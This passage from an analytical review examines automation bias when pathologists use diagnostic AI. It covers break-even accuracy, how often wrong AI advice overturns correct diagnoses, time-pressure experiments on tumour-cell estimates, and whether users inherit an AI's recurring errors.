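Under these assumptions, assistance improves average accuracy only if the AI is right on more than about 73% of cases.

The calculation optimistically assumes that the slides the AI gets wrong are no harder for the pathologist than the others. If unassisted accuracy on those slides is instead 75%, a wrong prompt lowers it by 32 points, to about 43%, and the break-even point rises to about 81%. The liver AI's accuracy of 84.2% was above both break-even points, but not by much.

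These calculations are illustrative. They apply odds ratios estimated for a given pathologist and a given slide to one average baseline, which is an approximation. The ratios are also uncertain. The first break-even figure is 48% at the most favourable end of both confidence intervals and 87% at the least favourable. The counts behind the table allow a check that doesn't use the odds ratios. Assisted pathologists were right on 725 of the 741 readings where the AI was right and on 79 of the 139 where it was wrong. At those rates, the AI would have to be right about 80% of the time for assisted pathologists to match the 89.8% accuracy they achieved alone.

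The same AI scored 88.5% on slides from the public collection that supplied its training data and 84.2% on Stanford's slides. The first figure comes from only 26 slides, so the drop may be due to chance. But because the margin is only four points, another drop of the same size at the next hospital would roughly eliminate the benefit.

Break-even points vary widely between readers and tools. In *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis*, which tested people reading X-ray images, accuracy rose by 13.4 percentage points when the AI was right and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong. The same calculation gives a break-even point of 26%. For the students, who gained 13.0 points from right feedback and lost 9.6 to wrong feedback, it was 42%. The participants answered before they saw any feedback, which may have made them harder to mislead than the liver pathologists, who had to consult the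 AI before recording anything.

The break-even point may also move as the AI improves. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing*, a study of software that warns doctors about drug errors, cites research in which people were more prone to automation bias when the automation was highly accurate. They stop checking advice that is nearly always right. With the first set of figures above, an AI that is right on 95% of slides would raise a pathologist's accuracy from 90% to about 96%. If the pathologist came to trust it so much that they caught none of its errors, accuracy would be about 92.6%. Blind trust in a very good AI can therefore still raise average accuracy, but the laboratory would then report a wrong diagnosis for every slide the AI got wrong.

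These sums all count a missed cancer and a false alarm as one error each, so they don't reflect how serious a mistake is. A hospital could reasonably reject an AI that prevented ten minor errors but caused one missed carcinoma.

### How often wrong advice overturns a right answer

The losses in the liver study look large compared with the figures usually quoted for medicine as a whole. According to Rosbach and colleagues, a systematic review by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt found negative consultations at rates of 6% to 11%. Rosbach and colleagues found a rate of about 7% in their own experiment on tumour cell percentages. They also cite a 2017 review by Lyell and Coiera for a meta-analysis in which faulty decision support made a wrong clinical judgment 26% more likely. That is a relative increase, so if doctors would get 20% of cases wrong without support, they would get about 25% wrong with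 faulty support.

Neither review has much direct evidence on pathologists. The research behind the 26% figure covered tasks such as reading heart tracings and giving drugs. None of the negative consultation studies that Goddard and colleagues reviewed was in pathology, and most did not involve images. A clinician can quickly look up a drug dose and get a definite answer, but a pathologist who doubts an AI's opinion of a tumour often has only their own reading of the slide to check it against.

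The percentage of negative consultations also depends heavily on what the researchers divide by, as a recent lung study shows. In *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had eight pathologists diagnose 658 cases twice, four weeks apart, with and without PulmoFoundation, an AI the team had built itself. The tasks included telling benign from malignant tissue in frozen sections, which surgeons need during an operation, and working out where a metastasis came from. With the AI, accuracy rose from 83.2% to 91.7%, a much bigger gain than in the liver study, and median diagnostic time fell by 18.3%.

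In 120 readings where the AI's output was wrong, the pathologists adopted its error 93 times (78%). In only 12 of those 93 had the same pathologist been right without the AI. In the other 81, the pathologist had already got the case wrong alone, so the AI failed to help but didn't take away a correct diagnosis.

Pathologists gave up a correct judgment for the AI's wrong advice in 12 of 120 readings, or 10%, which is in line with the older reviews. But the 120 readings include many cases that the pathologist could not have diagnosed correctly anyway. At most 39 could have been right without the AI, counting those 12 and the 27 in which the pathologist did not adopt the error. Pathologists therefore gave up at least 12 in 39 of their correct judgments, or nearly a third, when given wrong advice. The 10% is more useful for estimating harm to patients, and the larger figure is a better measure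 of how well pathologists hold to a correct opinion when the AI is wrong.

Results from biopsies of the larynx look similar. In *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology*, eight French pathologists sorted 115 slides into normal tissue, low-grade dysplasia, high-grade dysplasia and invasive carcinoma. Dysplasia is abnormal growth that can precede cancer, and no extra stain reliably distinguishes the two. The set contained 39 carcinomas, and the AI missed six of them. The eight pathologists made 48 diagnoses on those six slides with the AI's advice. In 19, they followed the AI and missed the cancer, and in the other 29 they diagnosed carcinoma. In five of the 19, the same pathologist had recognised the carcinoma without the AI.

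Five in 48 is again about 10%. The six slides were difficult, with crushed tissue, slanting cuts or a cancer growing beneath a normal surface. The AI had tagged its prediction on each as low-confidence, but the less experienced pathologists still followed it. They also made worse mistakes than the specialists. They called a carcinoma low-grade dysplasia or normal tissue, while specialists who got it wrong called it high-grade dysplasia, which doctors take much more seriously.

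Despite those five lost diagnoses, the pathologists missed carcinoma less often overall with the AI, in 35 of 312 readings compared with about 54 without it.

Even a count of negative consultations can exaggerate the harm, because pathologists also change their minds for reasons unrelated to the AI, as they did in the 2020 Paige Prostate study. The lung study had only 12 reversals and the larynx study only five, so a few unrelated ones would noticeably change the count. This is less of a problem for the liver study, because ordinary inconsistency would also have lowered accuracy on the slides where the AI was right, and accuracy on those slides rose.

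### Whether pathologists can tell good advice from bad

The often-repeated claim that pathologists follow an AI whether or not it is accurate comes from *Impact of artificial intelligence on pathologists' decisions* (Meyer, Khademi and colleagues, 2022). In an online experiment, 116 pathologists and students graded 12 prostate biopsies: four without advice, four with an AI's recommendation, and four with a recommendation plus information about the algorithm's accuracy and how it worked. Accuracy was 92% with the AI and 87% without it, and the extra information made no difference. The abstract concludes that pathologists are "willing to rely on AI regardless of accuracy or explanations". The review article *Harnessing artificial intelligence for prostate cancer management* repeats this as a finding that pathologists would trust AI regardless of its accuracy, and raises concerns about overdependence.

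Meyer and colleagues found that telling people an algorithm's accuracy rate did not change how much they relied on it. CAP Today's *Use of artificial intelligence in clinical diagnosis* (2022) explains that the algorithm was a mock-up that always displayed the correct grade, so the experiment could not show whether a pathologist would notice a wrong one.

Another problem is that the researchers recruited participants through an open Facebook group and did not verify their credentials. Participants scored 87% without the AI, far above the general pathologists in Google's grading study, so the 12 biopsies were probably easy. The abstract also gives an odds ratio of 13.30 for the effect of the AI, although the increase from 87% to 92% multiplies the raw odds by only about 1.7.

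A better test comes from radiology. In *Do as AI say* (2021), Gaube, Suresh and colleagues gave 138 radiologists and 127 other hospital doctors eight chest X-rays with written advice, which was wrong for two of them. Human experts had written all the advice, but the researchers told some participants that it came from an AI and others that it came from an experienced radiologist. Radiologists rated the wrong advice as clearly worse, and they also rated advice lower when they believed an AI had produced it. But the label made no difference to their diagnoses, and both groups of doctors did much worse on the cases with wrong advice. No group went without advice, so we can't tell how much of that gap came from good advice helping and how much from bad advice doing harm.

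Gaube and colleagues also describe wide differences between individuals, with 27.5% of the radiologists getting both of the wrong-advice cases wrong and 28.3% getting both right. With only two cases each, chance alone would produce nearly the same result. If every radiologist had an even chance of rejecting each piece of wrong advice, a quarter would get both cases wrong and a quarter would get both right. The figures are therefore little evidence that some doctors are gullible and others critical.

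Doctors may be warier of an AI than of a colleague. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* studied mammograms that two readers assess in turn, with an AI replacing the first reader. When the first opinion was wrong, the second reader's odds of reaching the right decision were about twice as high if that opinion came from the AI. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI, at 80.8% against 85.0%, because it raised more false alarms than human readers did. The second readers also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly flagged.

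### The cost of rejecting good advice

Those dismissed cancers are the main argument against too much caution. A pathologist determined never to be misled will also ignore a lot of good advice. Researchers call this under-reliance, and it harms patients in the same way as over-reliance.

In the larynx study, assisted pathologists got 35 carcinoma readings wrong, and the AI was also wrong on 19 of them. The paper describes 15 others (subtraction gives 16) in which the AI correctly predicted carcinoma, with high confidence in 12, but the pathologist diagnosed high-grade dysplasia. By this count, pathologists missed nearly as many carcinomas by rejecting correct advice as by going along with wrong advice, and three times as many as the five they missed by switching away from a correct diagnosis.

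The same paper reports that pathologists disagreed with the AI on 32% of readings. They corrected an AI mistake in about 30% of those disagreements, and in the rest the pathologist's diagnosis was wrong. Most of the cases where the AI was right and the pathologist wrong involved distinguishing normal tissue from low-grade dysplasia, a subjective distinction that matters little for treatment. The pathologists corrected the AI on all three slides where it mistook high-grade dysplasia for carcinoma, although the AI's confidence was high on two of them.

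In Meyer's experiment, every AI recommendation was correct, so anyone who always accepted the AI's grade would have scored 100%. The participants scored 92%, which means they saw the right answer and gave a different one roughly one time in twelve.

Pathologists are especially reluctant to change their answer once they have formed a view. *iSight* (2026) presents an AI for reading IHC and a test in which eight pathologists assessed 200 images before and after seeing its suggestions. When the two disagreed, the pathologists kept their own answer in roughly 70% to 79% of cases. Their accuracy improved but stayed below that of the AI alone, which contradicts the paper's claim that collaboration beats either party on its own. This result is still a poor reason to use the AI's output without review, because the AI might be less accurate on another hospital's slides.

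Pathologists therefore need to override the AI on the right cases. The most direct evidence comes from *Examination of Pathologist–AI Interactions and Their Impact on Pathologist Accuracy*, a study by Shamshoian and colleagues of HER2, a protein whose level helps doctors choose drugs for breast cancer. Pathologists score its IHC stain from 0 to 3+. In the study, 20 pathologists scored 200 cases with and without an AI, three weeks apart, and their scores were compared with those of five experts. The AI comes from PathAI, a company that lists the study among its own publications. With assistance, the pathologists agreed more with one another and recognised more of the cases that the experts had placed above the two lowest cut-offs.

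Some pathologists overrode the AI far more often than others, and those who scored more accurately by hand tended to make better overrides. This complicates the idea that the pathologist acts as a safety check on the AI, because the pathologists with the most to gain from its advice seem to be the least able to tell when to ignore it. The abstract gives no override rates, so the size of the effect is hard to judge.

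Shamshoian and colleagues also found that the AI's measured accuracy depended heavily on which experts sat on the reference panel. A different panel would presumably change which overrides counted as mistakes. Every count of "wrong" AI output has this weakness to some degree. It is slight in the liver study, where extra stains supported the diagnosis, and more serious for faint HER2 stains, on which experts disagree.

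As with Gleason grading, agreement among readers does not show who was right. In *AI-Assisted Scoring Improves Interobserver Agreement in Breast Cancer Biomarker Evaluation*, agreement between pathologists on HER2 categories rose from a kappa of 0.46 to 1.00 with AI. Complete agreement almost certainly means that every pathologist adopted the AI's category. If that category was wrong for a patient, a second pathologist using the same AI would not have caught the error.

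How often doctors reject an AI's advice can also change over time. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, Tan and Zentefis, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI that detects blood clots in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots it flagged at first, but only 12% by the second year. They may have learned that the AI was usually right, or they may have begun checking less carefully, and the rejection rate alone isn't enough to tell which. Reader studies last a few sessions, so they mostly measure how pathologists behave while they are still getting used to the tool.

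## Whether time pressure makes wrong advice more influential

A pathologist with a long queue of cases has less time to check doubtful AI advice, so wrong advice could do more harm on a busy day than in a quiet study session. One experiment in pathology has tested this directly. Rosbach and colleagues studied estimates of tumour cell percentages and reported the results in three papers. *Automation Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Decision-Making under Time Pressure in Computational Pathology* (Rosbach, Ganz and colleagues, 2024) gave the first results, a companion paper looked at mistakes that reader and AI share, and the 2026 journal version has the fullest analysis. All three evidently draw on the same readers and images, so they count as one piece of evidence.

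### What the readers did

Thirty-one experts finished the first round and 28 came back for the second. These 28 were 25 pathologists, two trainees and one member of a pathology department who was not a doctor. Fifteen had more than 15 years of experience. Working online, they estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 image patches. The patches came from public collections of breast and bowel cancer images. Experts had labelled the individual cells in these images, and the labels supplied the reference percentages.

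Rosbach and colleagues used a real AI so that readers would face realistic mistakes rather than invented ones. It found cells, sorted them into tumour and other, and calculated the percentage of tumour cells. They had trained it on one of the breast collections, which supplied only five of the 20 patches. The AI was highly accurate on about half of the patches and made substantial errors on the rest.

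Readers first estimated the patches without the AI. At least two weeks later, they estimated the same patches again with the AI's percentage on the screen. They could also switch on coloured dots marking each cell the AI had found, and they saw one example of a cell it classified as a typical tumour cell and one it classified as a typical normal cell.

Half of the patches in each round came with a 10-second countdown. The companion paper, *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2025), describes a bar at the top of the page that shrank and reddened. After 7.5 seconds, the software blurred the tissue and, in the assisted round, the AI's output. Readers could still submit an answer after the time ran out. The researchers first planned a seven-second limit, but pilot participants found it too short, so they used the fastest participant's average time instead. They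 randomized whether each reader began with or without the countdown, and with which set of ten patches.

The table shows the main results. Error is the absolute difference, in percentage points, between an estimate and the reference. The last two rows come from a regression explained later.

| | No countdown | Countdown |
|---|---|---|
| Mean error, unassisted | 13.55 | 15.29 |
| Mean error, assisted | 11.74 | 12.23 |
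| Negative consultations | 19 of 280 | 19 of 280 |
| Mean error in negative consultations | 19.42 | 27.79 |
| Weight on the reader's first estimate | 0.57 | 0.50 |
| Weight on the AI's estimate | 0.41 | 0.48 |

### Smaller errors on average

Mean error fell from about 14.4 points without the AI to 12.0 with it. The countdown added 1.74 points of error to unassisted readings and 0.49 to assisted ones, but this difference could easily be chance (p = 0.46), so it is weak evidence that the AI protected readers from the effects of hurrying.

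For these comparisons, the journal version reports the effect of the AI as F(1, 108) = 8.32, where 108 is roughly the number of independent pieces of information available for estimating chance variation. A test that compares 28 people with themselves should have 27. The 108 comes from multiplying 28 people by four conditions, which gives 112 averages, and subtracting one for each condition. That would be right if 112 different people had each contributed one average.

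The other reported results confirm this. If we use the four means in the table, the F of 8.32 and the same estimate of chance variation for every comparison, we get p = 0.19 for the countdown and p = 0.46 for the combination of countdown and AI, exactly as published.

The mistake probably made the test too cautious, because it treated lasting differences in skill between readers as noise. The benefit of the AI would most likely still appear in a correct test. The test's failure to detect an overall effect of the countdown is less reliable. When Rosbach and colleagues compared each reader's unassisted estimates with and without the countdown, accuracy did fall with the countdown (p = 0.045). But they used a one-tailed test, which looks for a change in one direction only, and the usual two-tailed test would give about 0.09.

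The order of the rounds is a bigger reason to doubt the AI's benefit. Every reader did the unassisted round first, and no group repeated the task without the AI, so some of the 2.4-point improvement may come from practice or from seeing the patches a second time. The comparison between countdown and no countdown is less affected, because both conditions occurred in both rounds.

### More judgments crossed the threshold wrongly than rightly

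Rosbach and colleagues counted a judgment as correct if it fell on the same side of the 25% sequencing threshold as the reference. In 67 of the 560 assisted estimates, the reader crossed the threshold to the AI's side. The AI was right in 29 of these and wrong in 38.

So the readers became more accurate on average, yet the AI's advice went along with nine more wrong crossings than right ones. Both can happen because average error counts every movement by its size, while the threshold counts only crossings. For example:

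- On one patch the reference is 70%. The reader first says 45%, the AI gives 72%, and the reader ends at 60%. The error shrinks from 25 points to 10, but both estimates are above 25%, so nothing crosses.
- On another the reference is 22%. The reader first says 20%, the AI gives 35%, and the reader ends at 28%. The error grows by only four points, from 2 to 6, but the estimate crosses to the wrong side.

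Over the two patches, mean error falls from 13.5 points to 8, but the only change that crosses the threshold is a negative consultation. Whether mean error or threshold crossings matter more depends on how the laboratory uses the estimate. If it only needs to know whether a sample has enough tumour DNA for sequencing, a large improvement at 70% makes no difference, while a small error at 22% could lead to a false negative genetic test.

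The AI did not necessarily cause all 38 cases. Readers made new estimates two weeks after their first ones, and the interface did not show them the first ones. A pathologist who estimates 23% today may well estimate 27% in two weeks even without AI, and if the AI's estimate was also above 25%, that counts as a negative consultation. The AI is also most likely to land on the wrong side of the threshold when the true percentage is close to it, which is where readers waver most too.

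This ordinary wavering probably doesn't explain all 38 cases. Their final estimates missed the reference by 23.61 points on average, which is too much for them all to be near misses around 25%. A group that read the patches twice without the AI would have shown how many crossings to expect without it.

### What the 7% is a percentage of

The experiment's best-known result is its 7% rate of automation bias, which is 38 negative consultations divided by all 560 assisted estimates. In a negative consultation, a reader abandons a correct judgment after wrong advice from the AI. This could not happen when the AI was right or the reader was wrong from the start, but the 560 include those estimates too. The 7% therefore depends on this particular mix of patches and is not the chance that a pathologist who is right will give way to an AI that is wrong.

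Finding that chance means dividing the 38 by the number of readings in which a correct first judgment met wrong advice. The journal version doesn't print that number, although its supplementary data should contain it. The published figures do allow a lower bound. The AI gave one percentage per patch, so if it was on the wrong side of 25% for $k$ patches, exactly $28k$ readings involved wrong advice. At most all of them began with a correct judgment, so

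$$\text{share overturned} \geq \frac{38}{28k}.$$

The AI was highly accurate on about half of the patches, so $k$ is unlikely to be much above 10. At $k = 10$, the share is at least 14%, twice the famous figure. At $k = 4$, it is at least 34%, similar to the minimum of nearly a third from the lung study by Guo and colleagues.

Rosbach and colleagues claim that automation bias is fairly stable across settings, on the grounds that their 7% falls within the 6% to 11% in the review by Goddard and colleagues. The same reasoning weakens this claim, because a better AI, or patches further from the threshold, would have lowered the 7% even if readers had been just as easy to mislead.

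*Five Strategies Against the AI Complacency Trap* (Casu, 2026), an article in the trade magazine The Pathologist, overstates the 7% figure. It says the figure "represents real patients receiving wrong answers", but the readers were looking at patches from public research collections in an online experiment, and no patient's treatment depended on their estimates. The article also uses the wrong denominator, describing the 7% as a share of cases in which the pathologist had first been correct. Casu is a co-founder of Elea.ai, which develops AI software for pathology laboratories.

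A hospital's own rate could be higher or lower than 7%. Rosbach and colleagues deliberately included difficult patches with dead tissue, uneven staining or many inflammatory cells, and three-quarters of the patches came from collections the AI had not trained on. A laboratory that tested an AI on its own slides before using it should see fewer errors, though its pathologists might then be less alert to them.

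### Frequency and severity under the countdown

There were 19 negative consultations in each time condition, so the countdown seems to have made no difference to how often pathologists accepted wrong advice. But even if every case were independent, a 95% confidence interval for the ratio between the two rates would run from about 0.5 to 1.9, so the countdown could have nearly halved the rate or nearly doubled it. Rosbach and colleagues say they may have had too few cases to detect an effect.

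The researchers conclude that the countdown made the bias more severe, because the final estimates in these cases were further from the reference with the countdown (27.79 points) than without it (19.42). Each group had 19 estimates, and they compared the groups using only descriptive statistics. The distances varied widely within each group, with standard deviations of 20.71 with the countdown and 17.37 without it. A rough calculation from these figures puts the 95% interval for the difference of 8.4 points at about −4 to 21, so the difference could be due to chance.

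The true uncertainty is greater, because one gullible reader or one badly misjudged patch could account for several of the 19. If the AI was far off on a patch and a few more readers followed it by chance under the countdown, the average would rise sharply even if no one had become more suggestible.

It is also unclear how much this kind of severity matters. Suppose the true percentage is 20%. A laboratory that acts only on the threshold would go ahead with sequencing whether the pathologist reported 30% or 50%. The larger error could still cause harm if someone later used the exact figure to interpret the genetic result.

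### The weight on the AI's number

A count of crossings ignores most of the data. To use all of it, Rosbach and colleagues measured how far each estimate moved. The ordinary weight of advice is negative when the reader moves away from the AI and greater than 1 when the reader moves beyond it, so they used a version that always falls between 0 and 1:

$$\text{reliance} = \frac{|\text{final} - \text{first}|}{|\text{final} - \text{AI}| + |\text{final} - \text{first}|}$$

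If the first estimate is 40%, the AI gives 60% and the final estimate is 50%, reliance is 10/(10 + 10) = 0.5, the same as the ordinary weight. But reliance ignores direction. If the reader instead moves away from the AI and ends at 30%, the ordinary weight is −0.5, while reliance is 10/(30 + 10) = 0.25, the same as if the reader had moved a quarter of the way towards the AI's estimate.

Average reliance was 0.51, and the companion paper reports that it rose from 0.49 to 0.55 under the countdown. A paired test across the 28 readers, this time with the correct 27 degrees of freedom, gave p = 0.017. This is the experiment's strongest statistical evidence that time pressure changes how readers use an AI.

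The regression gives a similar result. It predicts the final estimate from the reader's first estimate and the AI's value, using the best-fitting weight for each. Over all readings, the weights were 0.55 for the first estimate and 0.44 for the AI. The AI's weight was 0.48 with the countdown and 0.41 without it. Rosbach and colleagues fitted the two conditions separately and did not report a test of the difference. In their other regressions on groups of about this size, the standard error of the AI's weight was 0.03 or 0.04, so a gap of 0.07 is suggestive at best.

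Both measures have a weakness that comes back to the missing control group. Suppose a pathologist estimates every patch twice and never sees the AI's number. Each estimate is the true percentage plus an error. Some of that error recurs, because the same tissue misleads the same person in the same way, and the rest is fresh each time. The AI's number is also the truth plus an error. It contains information about the patch that the first estimate lacks, so it will help to predict the second estimate even though it had no influence on it. If the true percentages vary widely and the AI's errors are unrelated to the reader's, the regression will give the AI a weight of

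$$\frac{V_{\text{fresh}}}{V_{\text{fresh}} + V_{\text{recurring}} + V_{\text{AI}}},$$

where each $V$ is the variance of that error. For a reader who is as accurate as the AI and repeats half of the error variance, the weight is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5 + 1), or 0.25. A regression would report moderate anchoring in someone who had never seen the anchor.

The countdown should increase this false anchoring. Each reader saw the same ten patches under the countdown in both rounds, so the first estimates for those patches were hurried too. Unassisted error was 13% larger with the countdown, which means roughly 27% more variance. If all of that extra variance is fresh error, the weight in the example rises from 0.25 to 0.34, an increase of 0.09, compared with 0.07 in the experiment. The countdown should also inflate the reliance measure, because hurried estimates tend to differ more between rounds and any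 difference counts as reliance.

This is only an illustration, since nobody knows how many of the readers' errors were fresh and how many were recurring. The readers probably paid some attention to the number in front of them, but the illustration shows that both the size of the anchoring effect and its growth under pressure are uncertain.

Readers with less time can't assess the tissue as well, but they can still read the AI's percentage in a second, so it makes sense for them to rely somewhat more on the AI. Assisted readers lost only half a point of accuracy under the countdown, so if they did rely more on the AI, it doesn't seem to have hurt their overall accuracy much.

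The main safety question is whether time pressure makes readers rely more on bad advice in particular. Rosbach and colleagues split the readings by the quality of the advice, but not by quality and countdown together. Readers gave the AI's advice a weight of 0.74 when it was closer to the reference than their first estimate, and 0.30 when it was further away. The researchers interpret this as a sign that pathologists discount poor advice but don't fully ignore it. The gap is encouraging, but random error in the estimates inflates it. When the advice was good, the reader's first estimate was by definition relatively poor, so a second attempt would tend to be closer to the truth, and therefore to the AI's estimate, even without help.

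### Experience and confidence

More experienced readers relied on the AI less. Rosbach and colleagues sorted them into four bands, from under five years of experience to over 15, and reliance fell by 0.06 with each step, or 0.18 from the bottom band to the top. However, the bottom band had only two people.

Readers rated their confidence from 1 to 5 after each estimate. Each extra point of confidence in the unassisted round was associated with 0.03 less reliance on the AI later, a result of borderline significance (p = 0.050). Each extra point in the assisted round was associated with 0.08 more reliance. Average confidence rose from 3.30 without the AI to 3.64 with it.

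These findings don't establish that experience protects pathologists or that AI makes them overconfident. Reliance measures how far a reader moves towards the AI, whether the AI is right or wrong, so an experienced pathologist who moves less also gains less when it is right. Experienced readers may also give steadier estimates, and a reader whose two estimates are close together gets a low reliance score whatever they think of the AI. Readers rated their confidence after settling on an answer, so agreeing with the AI may have made them feel sure, rather than the other way round.

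In the assisted round, confidence ratings averaged 3.65 without the countdown and 3.63 with it, according to the companion paper. Unless the rating scale is too coarse to show a difference, readers felt about as sure of their answers under time pressure as without it.

### When reader and AI make the same mistake

Negative consultations start with a correct judgment, so they leave out cases where the pathologist is already wrong and the AI makes the same mistake. The companion paper examines these cases, called false confirmation. A pathologist may stop looking for a mistake once the AI agrees.

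Rosbach and colleagues selected the assisted estimates that missed the reference by more than five points and in which the first estimate, the AI's value and the final estimate all erred in the same direction. Of the 560 assisted estimates, 216 met both criteria. The researchers set no minimum for the AI's error, so the AI may have been only slightly off in some cases. Still, shared error was clearly more common than an overturned correct judgment.

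In these 216 cases, the final estimate was about 0.61 points from the AI's value for every point between that value and the reader's first estimate. Readers therefore ended closer to the AI's wrong value when their first estimate was already close to it. Arithmetic alone can produce this pattern, although it resembles confirmation bias. A reader who always moves 39% of the way towards the AI's value ends with 61% of the original gap, whether that gap was 5 points or 50.

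The paper acknowledges this and adds a second comparison. The AI's wrong estimate had a weight of 0.60 when it was within 15 points of the reader's own wrong estimate, and 0.43 when the two were further apart. Confirmation bias should produce this pattern, but the standard errors are 0.17 and 0.06, so the difference between the weights is smaller than its uncertainty. The comparison also uses only 78 readings in one group and 139 in the other.

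The difference in confidence is more convincing. Readers rated their confidence at 3.87 when the AI's wrong estimate was close to their own wrong estimate, and 3.24 when it was further away. The first group of patches may have looked easier. But if agreement itself reassures people, false confirmation could be more dangerous than a negative consultation, because a pathologist who feels certain has little reason to ask a colleague or count the cells.

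The researchers expected time pressure to make false confirmation worse, but they report the opposite. The 0.61 figure breaks down into 0.65 without the countdown and 0.56 with it. They suggest that hurried readers follow the AI whether or not it agrees with them, so automation bias masks confirmation bias. A simpler reading is that this repeats the anchoring result, since ending with 56% of the distance left means moving 44% of the way towards the AI, up from 35%. The researchers did not repeat their second comparison under the countdown, though it could have separated confirmation bias from a fixed weight. It is therefore still unclear whether time pressure makes a shared mistake harder to notice.

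### A countdown is not a caseload

Rosbach and colleagues say that pathologists' deadlines come from the number of specimens waiting rather than a time limit on each one. Readers had 10 seconds for each of ten patches, or 100 seconds per round. That is long enough to hurry someone but far too short to tire them, and estimating a tumour cell percentage is already a quick task. The readers also lacked the patient history and other slides from the case, and had no responsibility for the result.

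Pathologists working through a caseload can also make choices that the countdown prevented. With 80 slides to finish, a pathologist can spend ten minutes on one and ten seconds on the next, order a stain, or leave a difficult case for the morning. An AI's prompt may influence those choices, for instance by making a slide look safe to read quickly. The experiment could not detect this kind of harm in readers who got the same 10 seconds for every patch.

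Research outside pathology doesn't settle the matter either. Rosbach and colleagues cite one study in which people depended more on automation when time was short and another in which they depended on it less. Time limits made it harder for people predicting students' performance to move away from the AI's suggestion, but had no significant effect on anchoring in a study of shoppers judging prices.

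## Why checking could weaken under a heavy caseload

The countdown experiment was too brief to show how a full day of cases might affect checking. We therefore have to rely on indirect evidence from laboratory psychology, luggage screening, pathologists working under time pressure without AI, and cervical screening, where machines were already directing human readers in the 2000s.

### Most checks find nothing

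A pathologist who checks a prompt spends time on it whether the AI is right or wrong. If each check takes $t$ minutes, the AI is wrong on a share $e$ of slides, and the pathologist catches a share $d$ of its errors, then

$$\text{minutes of checking per caught error} = \frac{t}{e \times d}.$$

Suppose a pathologist spends a minute searching each lymph node slide that an AI leaves unmarked. If the AI is wrong on 5% of these slides and the pathologist catches 80% of its errors, each catch takes an average of 25 minutes of checking. With a better AI that is wrong on only 1%, each catch takes 125 minutes. On a busy day, this checking leaves less time for other patients' slides. A pathologist who shortens the checks will rarely notice any harm, because an overlooked tumour may come to light much later or not at all.

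People search less when they have an aid. *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening* (Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey, 2021) asked 45 novices to look for guns and knives in X-ray images of bags. Participants used the mouse to move a small window over each image, so the researchers could record how much of the image they uncovered. In half of the trials, a simulated aid that was right 85% of the time first indicated whether the bag held a weapon. When there was no weapon, participants stopped sooner and uncovered less of the image when they had the aid. Overall, they were right on 86.3% of images with the aid and 88.3% without it.

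Checking also takes more effort when the AI has marked nothing. A pathologist can usually judge an outlined spot at a glance, but confirming that an unmarked slide is clear takes a full search. Rosbach and colleagues cite research suggesting that the difficulty of verifying automated output may contribute to automation bias. If so, omission errors should be the greater danger in search tasks, because only a full search can prevent them.

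### Attention goes to the marks

Suppose an AI outlines a macrometastasis in one lymph node but misses a micrometastasis in the next. The pathologist confirms the outlined tumour, sees no other marks and moves on, so the report lists one positive node instead of two. The pathologist may never have considered whether the AI was right to leave the second node unmarked.

Rosbach and colleagues credit Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) with the idea that blind trust in automation often replaces a vigilant search for information. If so, automation bias depends partly on where people look, and good judgment doesn't help with tissue the pathologist hasn't examined. Most research on automation bias links it to multitasking, although it also occurs when people have only one task. Reading a slide is a single task, but pathologists in a busy department also deal with phone calls, trainees and urgent cases.

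In the luggage experiment, time pressure apparently led participants to concentrate on the likeliest part of the image at the expense of the rest. Within each half of the experiment, 70% of the weapons appeared in the same quarter of the image. Participants who had 10 seconds per image found weapons equally well wherever they were, but those who had 5 seconds did 4.8 percentage points better when the weapon was in the usual quarter.

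An AI's outlines may create the same kind of expectation, but the experiment did not test this. The aid indicated only whether a weapon was present, and participants learned the likely location from experience. They were also novices, while pathologists have a trained routine for working across a slide.

### The AI's number as a starting point

In classic experiments by the psychologists Tversky and Kahneman, even an irrelevant number pulled people's estimates towards it. They called the process anchoring and adjustment, because people start from the number and then move away from it. Adjustment takes effort, so a busy person could plausibly stop too early.

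An AI might count some of the inflammatory cells in a patch of bowel cancer as tumour and put the share of tumour cells at 40%. The pathologist sees that this is too high, lowers it to 30% and goes on to the next case. A longer look would have led to 20%, which is below the 25% threshold for sequencing.

Doctors give an AI's numbers considerable weight. In a study cited by Rosbach and colleagues, general practitioners assessed patients' cancer risk with an AI's help, and their average weight of advice was about 0.54. It is much less certain that this weight grows with pressure, because more variable estimates alone could explain the increase in the countdown experiment.

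### Learning the AI's mistakes

People who use an AI that repeatedly makes the same mistake may learn to make it themselves. Vicente and Matute (2023), in *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, tested this with lay participants and images of simulated tissue. Each image was a grid of 2,500 dark and light "cells", and participants diagnosed an invented disease by judging which colour was more common. The task was easy enough that unassisted participants made few errors.

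The simulated AI was right on most images but always wrong on one type, in which the two colours were split 40 to 60. In the first experiment, 169 psychology students saw ten images of this type. Those with the AI got an average of 2.21 wrong, compared with 0.69 for those without it.

The second experiment, with 199 people recruited online, examined what happened after the AI was removed. Participants got 35% of the critical images wrong with the AI, and they made more errors as the session went on. Once the researchers removed it, the error rate fell to 18%, still well above the 5% rate among participants who had never had it. People who had used the AI also tended to classify new images in the direction of its usual mistake when the images had an even split and therefore no right answer.

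In the third experiment, 197 people did the task both ways in different orders. The table gives the share of critical images they got wrong.

| Order | First 40 images | Next 40 images |
|---|---|---|
| AI first, then none | 37% | 33% |
| No AI first, then AI | 7% | 37% |

Practising without the AI did not protect participants from its mistakes once it was switched on. Noticing mistakes was not enough either, since about 81% of participants said they had detected some in the AI's recommendations.

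Something similar could happen in pathology if an AI regularly failed to mark deposits of a breast cancer whose cells resemble immune cells. After hundreds of slides, a pathologist might begin to pass over such areas even when reading without the AI. But pathologists know far more about tissue than the participants knew about coloured grids, and they learn from extra stains, colleagues and later operations. The researchers tested the participants immediately after removing the AI, so the experiments don't show how long the habit lasts.

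Vicente and Matute did not vary time pressure, but their results are relevant to caseload because errors increased with repetition. They attribute the increase to fatigue, habituation or growing trust. The longest assisted phase had only 60 images. A pathologist could see that many in a day, although a good AI's errors would be rarer and less uniform than those in the study.

### What a time limit does without AI

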